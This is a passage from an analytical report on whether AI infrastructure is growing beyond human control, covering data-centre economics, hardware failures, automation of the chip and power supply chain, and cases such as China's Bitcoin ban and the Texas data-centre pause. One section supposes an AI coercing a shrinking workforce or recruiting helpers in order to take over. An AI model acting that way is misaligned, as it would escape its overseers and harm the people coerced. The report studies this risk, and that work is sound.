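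Elsewhere, growth has produced opponents as well as supporters. Local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and projects worth $85 billion fell through in three years. The $85 billion equals about 15 per cent of global investment in data centres in 2025 alone. Opposition has ended many projects without visibly slowing the overall build-out, and a developer that loses one site can look for another.

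Governments have also changed the rules for connecting to the grid. Portfolio's *Nagy pofonba szaladhat bele az AI-szektor* (2026) reports that new rules favour credible applications, data centres that bring their own power supply, and those that can cut their demand when the grid is short of power. Some grid operators have paused new connections altogether. Most of the reforms, however, aim to make room for data centres with less disruption to everyone else, which is consistent with governments wanting the growth.

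### Who pays for the side effects

Residents near data centres worry about their electricity bills, and the evidence on whether data centres raise them is mixed. In the area where PJM runs the grid, which covers 13 American states and Washington, D.C., reserving power-station capacity for the year from June 2025 cost customers $14.7 billion. PJM's independent monitor calculated that they would have paid about $9.3 billion less without existing and expected data centres. The difference is nearly $140 for each of the area's roughly 67 million inhabitants, although businesses pay part of it. Some of the money reserves power for data centres that nobody has built yet.

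On the other hand, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that American states where electricity demand had grown most since 2019 tended to have smaller price increases. The IEA compares this to an airline, which can charge less per seat on a route that is always full. Both findings can be right. If a grid has spare capacity, a new customer helps pay for existing power lines, but once the spare capacity is gone, somebody has to build more.

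In 2024, Virginia's legislative auditors found that data centres were paying their full share of current electricity costs. They also found that the construction needed for unrestrained growth could add $14 to $37 a month, adjusted for inflation, to a typical household's electricity bill by 2040.

Data centres' emissions are on course to grow by 70 per cent by 2030, according to *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, TRT Haber's report on the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook*. The IEA expects American data centres to get about 60 per cent of their electricity from gas by then, Chinese ones about half of theirs from coal, and those in the European Union about 70 per cent from renewables. It had earlier projected that data-centre emissions would reach about 350 million tonnes in 2035, only around 2 per cent of global emissions from electricity.

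Water use depends heavily on the site. The Virginia auditors found that most data centres used no more water than a large office building, though a few used far more. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres used about 66 billion litres directly in 2023, and that the power stations supplying them used about twelve times as much. National totals don't show whether a particular town runs short of water in summer.

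Whether such costs reach the companies varies from one cost to the next.

| Cost | What makes data centres pay | What can still fall on others |
|---|---|---|
| Power lines and power stations | Connection fees and special tariffs for large users | Shared capacity charges, and equipment built for data centres that never open |
| Carbon dioxide | The EU's carbon price, passed on through electricity prices | Most of the damage from American gas plants, since the United States has no national carbon price |
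| Water | Metered charges and permits | Shortages in dry months, and water used at distant power stations |
| Noise and fumes from backup generators | Zoning rules and air-quality permits | Whatever nuisance the limits allow |

The growth therefore responds to some of its external costs much more than to others. Making companies pay for these costs might not slow it much. If governments charged $100 for each of the 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide projected for 2035, the bill would be $35 billion a year, less than 5 per cent of what four companies are spending on construction and equipment in 2026. A carbon price might change where the electricity comes from, but it would be unlikely to stop the building. A council that refuses planning permission has a far larger effect on a single project, because the project can't go ahead there at any price.

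### An ordinary boom?

A sceptic can explain all this growth without invoking evolution or a loss of control. Companies expect AI to be very profitable, so they build as fast as they can. If the profits disappoint, investors will stop paying and construction will slow, as it did after Britain's railway mania in the 1840s and the telecoms boom of the late 1990s.

The IEA says that the build-out has become too expensive for companies to fund from their own resources, which makes its pace sensitive to market sentiment. AI developers also depend largely on investors, because their revenue doesn't cover their spending. After the four big companies reported their results for the third quarter of 2026, their combined market value fell by almost $900 billion, according to Finance.ua. Shareholders' worries therefore affected the companies within days, while households worried about their electricity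 bills have to go through a regulator, which may take years.

Still, a loss of confidence wouldn't stop all construction. At the rate of the first nine months, the four companies' operations will generate about $660 billion in cash in 2026. If they paid their shareholders nothing, that would cover roughly nine tenths of this year's construction. Much of the cash comes from advertising and shopping, so it would count as outside support for the AI business, but it could last for years. Smaller companies and AI developers without such income would be in trouble much sooner.

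A bust would also leave the machines in place. Many investors in the British railways lost their money, but the trains kept running and people came to depend on them. The boom explanation is therefore a reason to doubt that growth will continue, but not that people will depend on what companies have already built.

The build-out may now be meeting physical limits before it runs out of money. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity it had ordered. In Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland, developers have planned far more data-centre capacity than the peak load the local grids can now carry. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to last until at least the end of 2027.

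Some developers hope to avoid the queue for a grid connection by burning gas on site. By August 2026 they had plans for about 180 gigawatts of gas plants for American data centres, almost as much as all the gas capacity in the European Union. But many of these plants may not be built, partly because gas turbines are scarce. In its earlier report, the IEA found that only about a fifth of the American on-site projects had begun clearing land or building, and it expected between 15 and 27 gigawatts to be running worldwide by 2030.

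Shortages keep the feedback gain down while they last, because a company can't turn its earnings into data centres if nobody can sell it the parts. But high prices also give suppliers a reason to build more factories, which is why the IEA thinks demand after 2030 could be higher than it projects. The memory shortage may therefore only delay the build-out.

### What a growth curve leaves out

Even perfect growth figures would leave the strength of the feedback uncertain. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a model in which AI research can start to amplify itself before anyone sees an acceleration, and can also progress rapidly without amplifying itself. The threshold, a gain of 1, is hard to detect because growth just above it looks much like growth just below it. Starting from one unit, three rounds add up to 3.15 units with a gain of 1.05 and 2.85 units with a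 gain of 0.95, a difference of about 10 per cent that measurement errors could easily hide.

The curves are even weaker evidence of whether anyone can steer the build-out. The same doubling of data centres' electricity use in five years could occur in a country whose government wants the industry and approves every application, or in one whose government has tried to limit the industry and failed. Nearly all the growth so far has taken place where governments welcomed the industry or at least made no serious attempt to limit the total.

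A gain above one also would not prove that people had lost control. Yeast in dough multiplies by itself, but a baker can slow it down by putting the dough in the fridge.

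## How much human labour the machines still need

The machine network still needs human workers to expand, and they could stop it by refusing to work. How well this protects them depends on how many workers the network needs and how easily machines or other people could replace them.

### From quartz to electricity

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, described what AI systems would have to do to keep multiplying if every human dropped dead. They would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines, put up buildings for the chips, and build power stations to run them. At present people and machines share the work roughly like this:

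| Stage | What machines do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Quartz mine | Dig, crush and wash the rock | Drive and repair the equipment, check purity |
| Wafer plant | Grow silicon crystals, slice and polish them | Set up and maintain the furnaces and saws |
| Lithography | Print circuit patterns on the wafers | Build, install and adjust the machines |
| Chip factory | Carry wafers from one process to the next | Fix the tools, find out why chips fail |
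| Data centre | Run the computing, detect many faults | Lay cables, replace servers and pumps |
| Power supply | Adjust output to demand | Overhaul power stations, repair lines after storms |

Machines do most of the repetitive work, while people install the equipment, fix it and deal with surprises. It is uncertain how many people this takes. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra debated when machines could do without people with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots. Cotra guessed that today's AI needs tens of millions of people. She wants someone to map the whole chain, count what people and robots do at each stage, and track how the numbers change.

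Such a count would depend on how far back along the supply chain it went. Clara Collier, who chaired the debate, found it hard to separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy. Unlike a robot, a human technician needs a canteen and a bus to get to work. But both need spare parts, and somebody has to build the machines that make those parts.

Engineers have been cutting factory staff for a long time, but all three of the following examples kept some people on site. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a computer-run system that made hoists and winches with three operators and a supervisor on each shift, where manual production would have needed about 30 operators. A Japanese government study in the 1970s aimed for a factory with 10 workers instead of about 750. In 1980 Fujitsu FANUC announced a plant where robots would make other robots "virtually without human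 intervention", although it planned to employ 100 supervisors.

### How often the hardware breaks

Training a large AI model takes thousands of GPUs (the chips that do most of the arithmetic) working in step. If one fails, the whole job usually stops. A chip can also produce wrong results without warning, which is called silent data corruption. This caused six interruptions in 54 days when Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 GPUs, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026).

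*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer and fuller record, from a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. The job stopped unexpectedly 678 times. Hardware caused 78 per cent of the interruptions, and faulty memory was the most common cause. There were 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, or about one every two and a half hours across the whole job if each server holds eight GPUs.

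Larger clusters break more often. If each of *n* parts lasts an average time *T*, the average gap between failures is *T*/*n*. *MCCL* (2026) gives the example of network links that each last five years, or about 2.6 million minutes. A cluster with 100,000 of them would lose one about every 26 minutes.

Estimates of the time between failures in a real cluster of 100,000 GPUs vary. Salpekar and colleagues estimate 18 minutes, *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of 30, and scaling up the failure rate of the 32,000-GPU job gives about 50. Even one failure every 50 minutes would mean nearly 30 a day.

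Software already does much of the work of handling server failures. In a test with about 1,500 deliberate failures, a tool built by Salpekar and colleagues identified the faulty server 97.8 per cent of the time. Other software removes the faulty server and brings in a spare. If a failure occurred every 18 minutes and the usual method stopped all 100,000 GPUs for ten minutes each time, they would be training only 44 per cent of the time. A new method raises this to 80 per cent by letting the unaffected groups of GPUs keep training.

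People are still needed when a fault is hard to find. Numerical errors, including silent data corruption, stopped the 32,000-GPU job 37 times. Engineers traced all 37 interruptions to seven machines, but the investigations took from several hours to several days.

People also have to repair or replace what breaks. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM found its AI hardware failed at a rate of 2 to 5 per cent a month, and that much of it had to go to the supplier for repair. If nobody repaired anything and every failure were permanent, half the machines would be gone after about 34 months at the lower rate and 14 months at the higher one. The decline could be slower, because some failures disappear after a restart, or much faster if a cooling pump or the local grid failed. Better software gets more work out of the surviving machines but can't replace failed parts such as memory chips.

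### Closure

Engineers who studied a self-replicating lunar factory for NASA in 1980 used the term "closure" for the share of its own parts and tasks that a system can supply. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) divides this into closure of matter, energy and information. A fully closed factory would make all its own parts, generate its own power and control its own work. It would also have to make enough of every part, fast enough.

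Earlier studies of manufacturing in space found that factories that didn't copy themselves could reach 90 to 96 per cent closure. The rest would come from Earth as "vitamin parts", which are light but hard to make, such as ball bearings, precision instruments and microelectronics. AI runs on microelectronics, so a self-sufficient machine network would have to make a kind of part that the space factories would have imported.

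A system can grow enormously on a small supply of vitamins. At 96 per cent closure by weight, each imported tonne is enough for 25 tonnes of new factory. At 99 per cent, it is enough for 100 tonnes. In general, with closure *c*, one tonne of imports supports

1 / (1 − *c*)

tonnes of factory. But if the imports stop, the factory can't build a complete copy of itself at any closure below 100 per cent.

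Making the remaining parts can require other parts that the machines can't yet make. To make its own ball bearings, a factory needs a grinding machine, which has parts that the factory may not make either. The list of missing parts ends only if each one adds, on average, fewer than one new part, the same threshold as for feedback gain. The engineers thought the list would end because the world's industry already makes all its own machines, but that industry relies on human labour. They didn't know how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

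They also found that supplying the last few per cent of the chemical elements a factory needed would take by far the most lunar soil. Processing between 2 and 14 tonnes of soil for each tonne of factory would supply more than 90 per cent of the elements. Supplying all of them took 45 tonnes for a simplified factory that used 18 elements, and nearly 3,000 for one that used the same mix of 84 elements as American industry. The Earth has much richer ores, so these figures don't apply here, but simpler machines would also make it easier to supply every element on Earth.

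### The last per cent of the work

Nobody has counted the people who sustain today's AI, but 20 million would fit Cotra's guess. If that figure is right, automating 99 per cent of their work would leave the equivalent of 200,000 full-time jobs, and automating 99.9 per cent would leave 20,000.

The number of people needed could exceed the number of full-time jobs, because the work is scattered across mines, grids and cable routes. Lee's examples are climbing telephone poles and crawling through narrow spaces to connect fibre-optic cables. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the 1 per cent of a task that its robots can't do, that person has to be in Chile. If the 20 million worked at 400,000 sites, with 50 people at each, automating 99 per cent of the work would leave half a full-time job per site. But if every site still needed its own worker, 400,000 people would remain. Crews who travel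 between sites could reduce that number.

Binder (2026) uses similar arithmetic in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* to argue that the last few tasks won't hold back growth for long. If people have to do one task in 20, he says, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers, because people freed from the other 19 tasks can do the one that remains. This assumes they can learn it and are willing to go where the work is.

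The last per cent of the work, which people still do, may only loosely limit how large the machine network can grow, but it determines whether the network could survive without them. A network with 99 per cent of its work automated could be a hundred times as large as today's with the same number of workers, and could still break down if they all left.

### Five years or fifty

Self-sufficient AI would need working mines, factories and robots as well as intelligence. Cotra thinks it could exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee puts the chance of it existing within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens. Both forecasts are personal judgements, not based on any measurement of how self-sufficient AI is now.

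Lee and Cotra disagree about whether robots mainly lack good bodies or good brains. Lee stresses that human hands are full of touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force. A robot that can dance may still crush what it picks up. Cotra thinks cognitive ability is the bigger bottleneck, as she thinks it was for self-driving cars. Binder supports her by pointing out that people have used remote-controlled manipulators to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, and that amputees have farmed and welded with simple hooks. His examples are good evidence that clumsy hands can do a lot under skilled control, but weaker evidence that machines could do without people, because people maintained the manipulators and a farmer with a hook still has the rest of a human body.

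Lee is at least as worried about repair. A human body can work for decades with food and rest, and a cut finger heals. A robot whose elbow motor wears out every week would cost too much to keep. Six years ago, he reported on a company whose delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots still aren't everywhere, and he suspects maintenance and low profits are among the reasons.

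Cotra asks whether a steady doubling in robot production would settle the matter. If manufacturers started at 10,000 humanoid robots a year and doubled output each year, they would have built a million in about seven years and 100 million in about 13, assuming none broke. Cotra says an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, while Lee talks of 100 million to a billion robots, so they disagree partly about how many robots would be enough.

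Lee and Cotra also disagree about tacit knowledge, which workers have but haven't written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry vanishes but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists know which settings keep a particular machine working. Cotra expects that by the time AI had to replace these specialists, companies would have trained it in their skills because that was profitable, or that AI would relearn the skills by trial and error. Lee's example may make the problem look harder than it is, since AI could work beside the specialists for years before replacing them.

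Lee also doubts that companies will want to automate everything, because in most jobs it is cheaper to have a specialised machine do 95 to 99 per cent of the work and hire a person for the rest. Cotra answers that demand for AI chips will soon exceed supply, so anything that helps build new chip factories faster will pay well. She also thinks AI companies are too keen on new technology to delay adoption by more than a couple of years once the AI is capable enough.

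High demand gives a company a good reason to build more factories, but not necessarily to remove its last few workers, unless such workers are hard to find. Lee seems to have the better argument here. Cotra's best reply is that nobody would have to automate these workers' tasks one by one, because general-purpose robots might learn them along with everything else, much as language models learned coding and essay writing from the same broad training.

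She also thinks an AI much more intelligent than people might do without humanoid robots by designing tiny self-copying machines based on biology and directing laboratory workers to make them. Lee thinks this technology could take decades to develop.

### Signs to watch

Cotra and Lee would both watch humanoid robots. Cotra wants to see how fast their hands improve and their production grows, and whether robots take over more of the tasks along the chip and power chain. Lee would look mainly at the humanoids' number, abilities, price and ease of repair. If other robots improve quickly but companies make few humanoids, he will take that as a sign that people are still essential.

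Robot prices in 2026 support Cotra's view. Binder reports that Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500 and that Tesla is said to be aiming to sell a full-size one for $20,000. He also says robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. But Cotra believes companies make only thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids, and she says they aren't very useful yet.

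Lee's question about repair matters even if robots are cheap. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock, in place of labour that costs $30 an hour, would pay for itself in six weeks. That is a saving of about $5,000 a week before repairs. If repairs cost $2,500 a week, the robot would take 12 weeks to pay for itself. If they cost $5,000 a week, it would practically never pay for itself. The same is true of a robot that works at a fifth of a person's speed and needs $1,000 of repairs a week. The time between breakdowns would therefore be a better guide to whether robots save money than another price cut.

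An automated factory that runs without workers on the production floor is evidence of closure only if machines also repair it and make its parts.

### Robots that build robots

Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues that if AI could do all the cognitive work that people do, it could also operate robots, and those robots could build more robots. To estimate how fast such an economy could grow, he uses official US tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others.

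Binder estimates that physical output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included. Today there is little point in building factories faster than people can staff them, so Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce. An economy that can make its own workers can reinvest much more. Binder estimates that its output would still double every 20 months if it reinvested only half.

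The change would start slowly. Binder expects total production to take several years to double, because there are few robots now and few machine tools to build them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

Forethought, a research group in Oxford, described a similar sequence in 2025. AI would first make human workers more productive by directing them. Later, robot factories would build more robot factories, about once a year with existing technology.

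Binder's estimate shows how fast an economy might grow after full automation, but not how close full automation is, because he assumes that machines can already do every job in the tables. He also says that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would hardly change the growth rate. That would allow for robots that lasted six months instead of five years, but not for robots that lasted a week, which would have to be replaced 260 times as often.

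### The case for slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects changes of this kind to take decades. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he writes that factory owners gained little when they first replaced their steam engines with electric generators. The large gains came after they had rearranged the whole factory around the assembly line, with new training, hiring practices and labour laws, and that took 40 years.

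He also argues that AI's capability is improving much faster than its reliability. His team tested models from three leading companies, released over about two years. Their accuracy rose sharply, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70 per cent accuracy might always succeed at the same 70 per cent of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably at any task. A company would much prefer the first agent, because it could give the other 30 per cent to people.

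The preference could be reversed for machines working without people. Suppose a chip factory needs 1,000 repairs a month and its robots complete 99 per cent of them. If the failures are random and do no damage, a second attempt leaves only one repair in 10,000 undone. If the robots always fail at the same 1 per cent of repairs, ten more faults go unrepaired each month. People can easily deal with ten faults a month, so the factory's owner might be satisfied with robots that could never run it alone.

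Binder thinks that slow adoption would delay the industrial explosion by a few years at most. He compares human-level AI to newly arrived skilled workers, who can start without anyone rebuilding the factory first. AI as Normal Technology rejects the idea of a drop-in replacement because it didn't work for electricity. That comparison has a weakness, though, because AI might help redesign a factory, which an electric motor couldn't do. Narayanan's talk is mostly about office work and software. Its lesson plausibly applies to mines and chip plants, since buildings and equipment are slower to change than code, but the 40 years that electricity took are a single precedent, not a forecast for robots.

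### When only a few workers are needed

AI's dependence on human workers protects people less as the number of workers it needs falls. Cotra worries about the point at which AI needs only thousands or hundreds of workers, because it could then coerce enough people or find enough willing helpers. She also thinks AI systems could take over the world while still relying on people for some physical tasks. In Lo and Zhao's model, machines can lose their incentive to help people long before they can do without them.

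Higher pay could keep a small workforce in place without threats. An extra $100,000 a year for each of 200,000 workers would cost $20 billion, less than 3 per cent of what four companies plan to spend on buildings and equipment in 2026. A million dollars each for 2,000 workers would cost $2 billion. A government or company that wanted to keep its AI running against everybody else's wishes could pay the same sums.

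A smaller workforce could also have more power per person. If only 2,000 people in the world can repair a certain machine, a few hundred of them can do great damage by walking out, and they could organise much more easily than 20 million strangers could. But they might use that power to ask for higher pay, which would not help the people living downstream of the factory.

Workers' power to refuse depends on their skills being rare. Lee thinks an AI could run a whole society a decade or more before robots could do everything, through people who wore cameras and earpieces and followed its instructions. He believes this would take tens of millions of people and hopes they would refuse. But if the AI supplied the expertise, the workers would need little training, so anyone who refused could be replaced by someone who was willing.

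## What happened when digital systems failed or were restricted

Nobody has yet tested what would happen if the people who keep AI running refused to work, but faults, bans and company decisions have stopped some AI systems and other digital systems. These stoppages are natural experiments, meaning sharp changes that no researcher arranged. Their effects are harder to isolate than those in a laboratory experiment, because other things usually change at the same time.

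### Two outages

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, where a mistake can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024 it sent an update that made the software look for a 21st piece of data when it had received only 20. Computers crashed, restarted and crashed again. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

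By then about 8.5 million computers had crashed. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports that this was under 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many of the crashed computers belonged to large organisations. The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown* describes television stations going off air, flights being disrupted and hospitals cancelling appointments.

Many machines crashed before they could download the correction, so technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that over 97 per cent of the company's Windows users were back online after five days and about 99 per cent after ten. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the number online usually varies by about 1 per cent from week to week, so 99 per cent was roughly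 normal.

People often fell back on pen and paper. Some airlines wrote boarding passes by hand, and some doctors in England took handwritten notes. Most American airlines recovered within a day or two, but Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its system for assigning crews couldn't catch up. The same fault hit all these airlines, so how long the disruption lasted also depended on how each one had organised its computers.

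The second outage began at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies. On the night of 19 October 2025, two programs that maintain the internet address of an Amazon database interfered with each other and left the address blank. The automatic system couldn't restore the address, so engineers did it by hand.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) dates the whole event from 11.48 p.m. to 2.20 p.m. the next day, about 14 and a half hours. The database recovered in under three hours. Other Amazon services that relied on it kept having trouble for nearly 12 hours more, partly because of the backlog. The messaging app Signal stopped working, and so did thousands of websites, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?*

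Cloud customers often protect themselves by spreading their systems over several data centres in one region. That didn't help here, because the database served the whole region. Some companies had written instructions for switching elsewhere, but following them required Amazon controls that had also failed, according to Akamai. (Akamai sells competing services, so it has a reason to dwell on this.)

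After the outage, engineers argued about whether to use several regions or leave public clouds (InfoQ, 2025). Many companies could sensibly do neither. Suppose a shop loses $1,000 for every hour its website is down, and a standby copy in another region costs $2,000 a month. One such outage every two years, lasting about 14.5 hours, would cost the shop about $14,500, while the standby would cost $48,000 over the same period.

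Outages come without warning, so they can make people look more dependent on a system than they would be with a year to replace it. They can also hide dependence, because people expect the service to return and put off work for a day that they couldn't put off for a year, such as hospital appointments.

### When the fallback is a person's skill

In some jobs, a person who can do the work without the machine is a better fallback than paper. That person's skill may fade if the machine usually does part of the job.

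In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to point out suspicious growths in the bowel. After the AI arrived, the centres still did some examinations without it. The researchers looked only at unassisted examinations, 795 from the three months before the AI arrived and 648 from the three months after.

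The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after, a drop of 60 patients per 1,000. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The researchers didn't assign patients to the two periods at random, and the drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The centres also did nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have done worse because they were more tired or rushed. The study didn't test how quickly doctors could regain the skill. It is a reasonable warning that even experts can get worse within months, but the finding needs to be replicated.

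If the effect is real, losing AI could do more harm to a clinic after a few months of use than in the first week, because by then its doctors might miss more on their own than they did before they had AI.

### China bans Bitcoin mining

Outages reveal little about steering, because everybody involved wanted the system back. China's government wanted Bitcoin mining gone.

Bitcoin is a digital currency whose record of payments is stored on thousands of computers instead of at a bank. About every ten minutes, one computer adds a batch of payments, called a block, to the record. To do so, it must first find a number that gives a sufficiently small result when a fixed formula combines it with the block. Nobody knows a shortcut, so specialised machines make trillions of guesses a second, a process called mining. Whoever finds the number first receives newly created bitcoins, 6.25 per block in 2021,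 plus fees from the people making the payments.

A miner with 1 per cent of the world's mining power wins about 1 per cent of the blocks, whoever the miner is and wherever the machines are. No company pays the miners, so a government can't stop the payments by ordering a company to end them.

The software also adjusts the difficulty of the puzzle. After every 2,016 blocks, which should take 20,160 minutes or two weeks, it calculates

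new difficulty = old difficulty × 20,160 / minutes taken.

If a ban in one country removes 40 per cent of the machines, blocks arrive every 16.7 minutes instead of every ten, until the next adjustment makes the puzzle easier and brings the average back to ten. After that, 40 per cent fewer machines share the same number of new coins per day, so miners in other countries earn 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times as many coins per machine as before the ban.

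In May 2021 the Chinese government announced a crackdown on cryptocurrency mining, citing financial risk. Provinces shut down mining operations over the following weeks, and in September the government banned mining nationwide. Researchers at Cambridge estimate where mining takes place from the locations that groups of miners report. TechSpot gives their estimates for April and August, and Cambridge Judge Business School gives those for the following months, up to January.

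| Share of world mining power | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | None reported | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% |

*Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) ranked Kazakhstan and Russia next after the United States in August. Meanwhile, according to Verdict, the world's total mining power fell by up to 40 per cent and then recovered, and by early 2022 it had reached a new high.

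The reported figure of zero for Chinese bitcoin mining was probably wrong. Chinese miners seem to have hidden behind foreign internet addresses until they felt safe, according to South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year*. Hidden miners still contribute to the world total, so the fall in that total gives a rough estimate of how much Chinese mining stopped. China's share had been 46 per cent. If the total fell by 40 per cent and miners elsewhere kept going, the ban had stopped at least 40 of those 46 percentage points, or nearly nine tenths of Chinese mining, at the lowest point.

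China's ban on cryptocurrency mining reduced mining worldwide for no more than a few months. By January, the world total was slightly above its old level and China's share was 21 per cent, which left the country with roughly half its former mining power.

Other causes contributed. Bitcoin lost nearly half its value in the spring of 2021, which would have persuaded some miners to switch off even without a ban. Its price hit a record in November, which encouraged people everywhere to buy machines. China's share of mining had also been shrinking since 2019, when it was about three quarters. But a fall in price would have hurt miners in Texas as much as those in Sichuan, so it can't explain why Chinese mining in particular collapsed. The later rise better explains how quickly total mining recovered.

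The mining machines also caused problems in the places they were moved to. Kazakhstan's grid ran short of power, and its operator cut off miners in early 2022. *Revisiting Bitcoin's carbon footprint* (de Vries et al., 2022) estimated that the share of renewable electricity in mining fell from about 42 to 25 per cent, partly because miners had lost access to Chinese hydropower. The ban might therefore have increased global emissions.

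A ban by nearly every country at once could have worked much better. If 99 per cent of the mining machines stopped just after a difficulty adjustment, a block would take 1,000 minutes on average, and the next adjustment would be almost four years away. The adjustment rule that protected Bitcoin from one country's ban would leave it barely able to process transactions, unless the remaining users agreed to change the software.

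AI data centres would be harder to move than mining machines, which need electricity and a modest internet connection and can be housed by the hundreds in shipping containers. An AI data centre needs cooling, fast links and extensive construction. AI also has no formula that raises the remaining operators' income when one country closes its data centres, but an ordinary market has a similar effect because scarce computing power becomes more expensive, which attracts builders elsewhere.

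### Grid limits in Dublin

A government that wants fewer data centres can refuse to connect new ones to the grid, as Ireland did around Dublin. In November 2021 its energy regulator told the grid companies to consider whether an applicant wanted to build where power was short and whether it would bring its own generators. The national grid operator, EirGrid, then indicated that it wouldn't accept new data centres in the Dublin area until about 2028.

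Data centres' share of Ireland's metered electricity nevertheless rose from 14 per cent in 2021 to 22 per cent in 2024, according to the country's statistics office. Companies that already had connection agreements could keep adding servers to their buildings. Growth in data centres' electricity use slowed from 31 per cent in 2022 to 20 per cent in 2023 and 10 per cent in 2024. The restriction may have contributed, although growth would slow anyway as existing buildings filled up.

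The Irish state blocked most new data centre connections to the grid near Dublin for four years. Some developers tried to get around this by connecting to the gas network and generating their own electricity. In December 2025 the regulator opened a new route to the grid. A new data centre must provide generators or batteries that match its demand and, after a transition period, cover 80 per cent of its use with additional Irish renewable power. The state kept control over growth by changing the conditions for it.

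### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking to connect to the state's main grid and barred these projects from moving forward until regulators had finished. Companies had requested 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand, and about 90 per cent of new requests came from data centres, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). The National Law Review's *Texas Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending a Statewide Audit* notes that much of the requested capacity was speculative, and that the order listed what developers had to disclose but not the criteria for passing.

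The order left several ways out:

- A developer could build its own power plant. Chevron had already announced a gas plant in West Texas for a Microsoft data centre.
- A site that needed between 25 and 75 megawatts only had to complete a survey. More than 150 such sites were planned, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026).
- A company could build around El Paso, which the main Texas grid doesn't serve. KETR's *Data center approvals in Texas halted until audits completed* (2026) notes that several large data centres were already going up there.

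Even for large projects on the main grid, the pause may have changed little at first. Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, said that the order was not a moratorium on development. The grid operator, ERCOT, postponed some steps in its current round of connection studies but kept the 9 April 2027 deadline for the results, so developers waiting for them would have had to wait until spring even without the audit.

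Abbott tightened the pause on 21 September by telling the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centres, according to Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026). The regulator suspended some permits that were issued anyway and shut down its automatic filing system, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

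Suspending a permit didn't always stop construction. The *Houston Chronicle* compared records and satellite images for 14 projects and found that construction had advanced at at least six. Some developers relied on other permits and some had no active permit, according to a *Chronicle* passage quoted in Off the Kuff's *The data center pause is officially over*. The companies said they had followed the regulator's instructions.

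On 3 November Abbott lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium until legislators passed stricter laws. Ten days later his office told the regulator to resume work on data center permits. One of the first went to SpaceX for a $24 billion site, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn* reports that builders hurried to get approval before Hinojosa took office, so announcing a restriction in advance can speed up the activity it is meant to slow.

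The grid audit was still unfinished in early December 2026. ERCOT planned to complete it by 10 December and discuss it with the state's utility regulator on 17 December. About 95 per cent of the projects had answered ERCOT's questions, but only six of more than 400 were willing to make their answers public, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

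The pause left the state's existing data centres running, so websites stayed online and hospitals kept their records. It mainly hurt developers, builders and towns that had hoped for the tax revenue.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Companies also restrict their own systems. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed older models, including GPT-4o, from ChatGPT's menu with little warning. Users complained that the new model was colder, and some said they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o.

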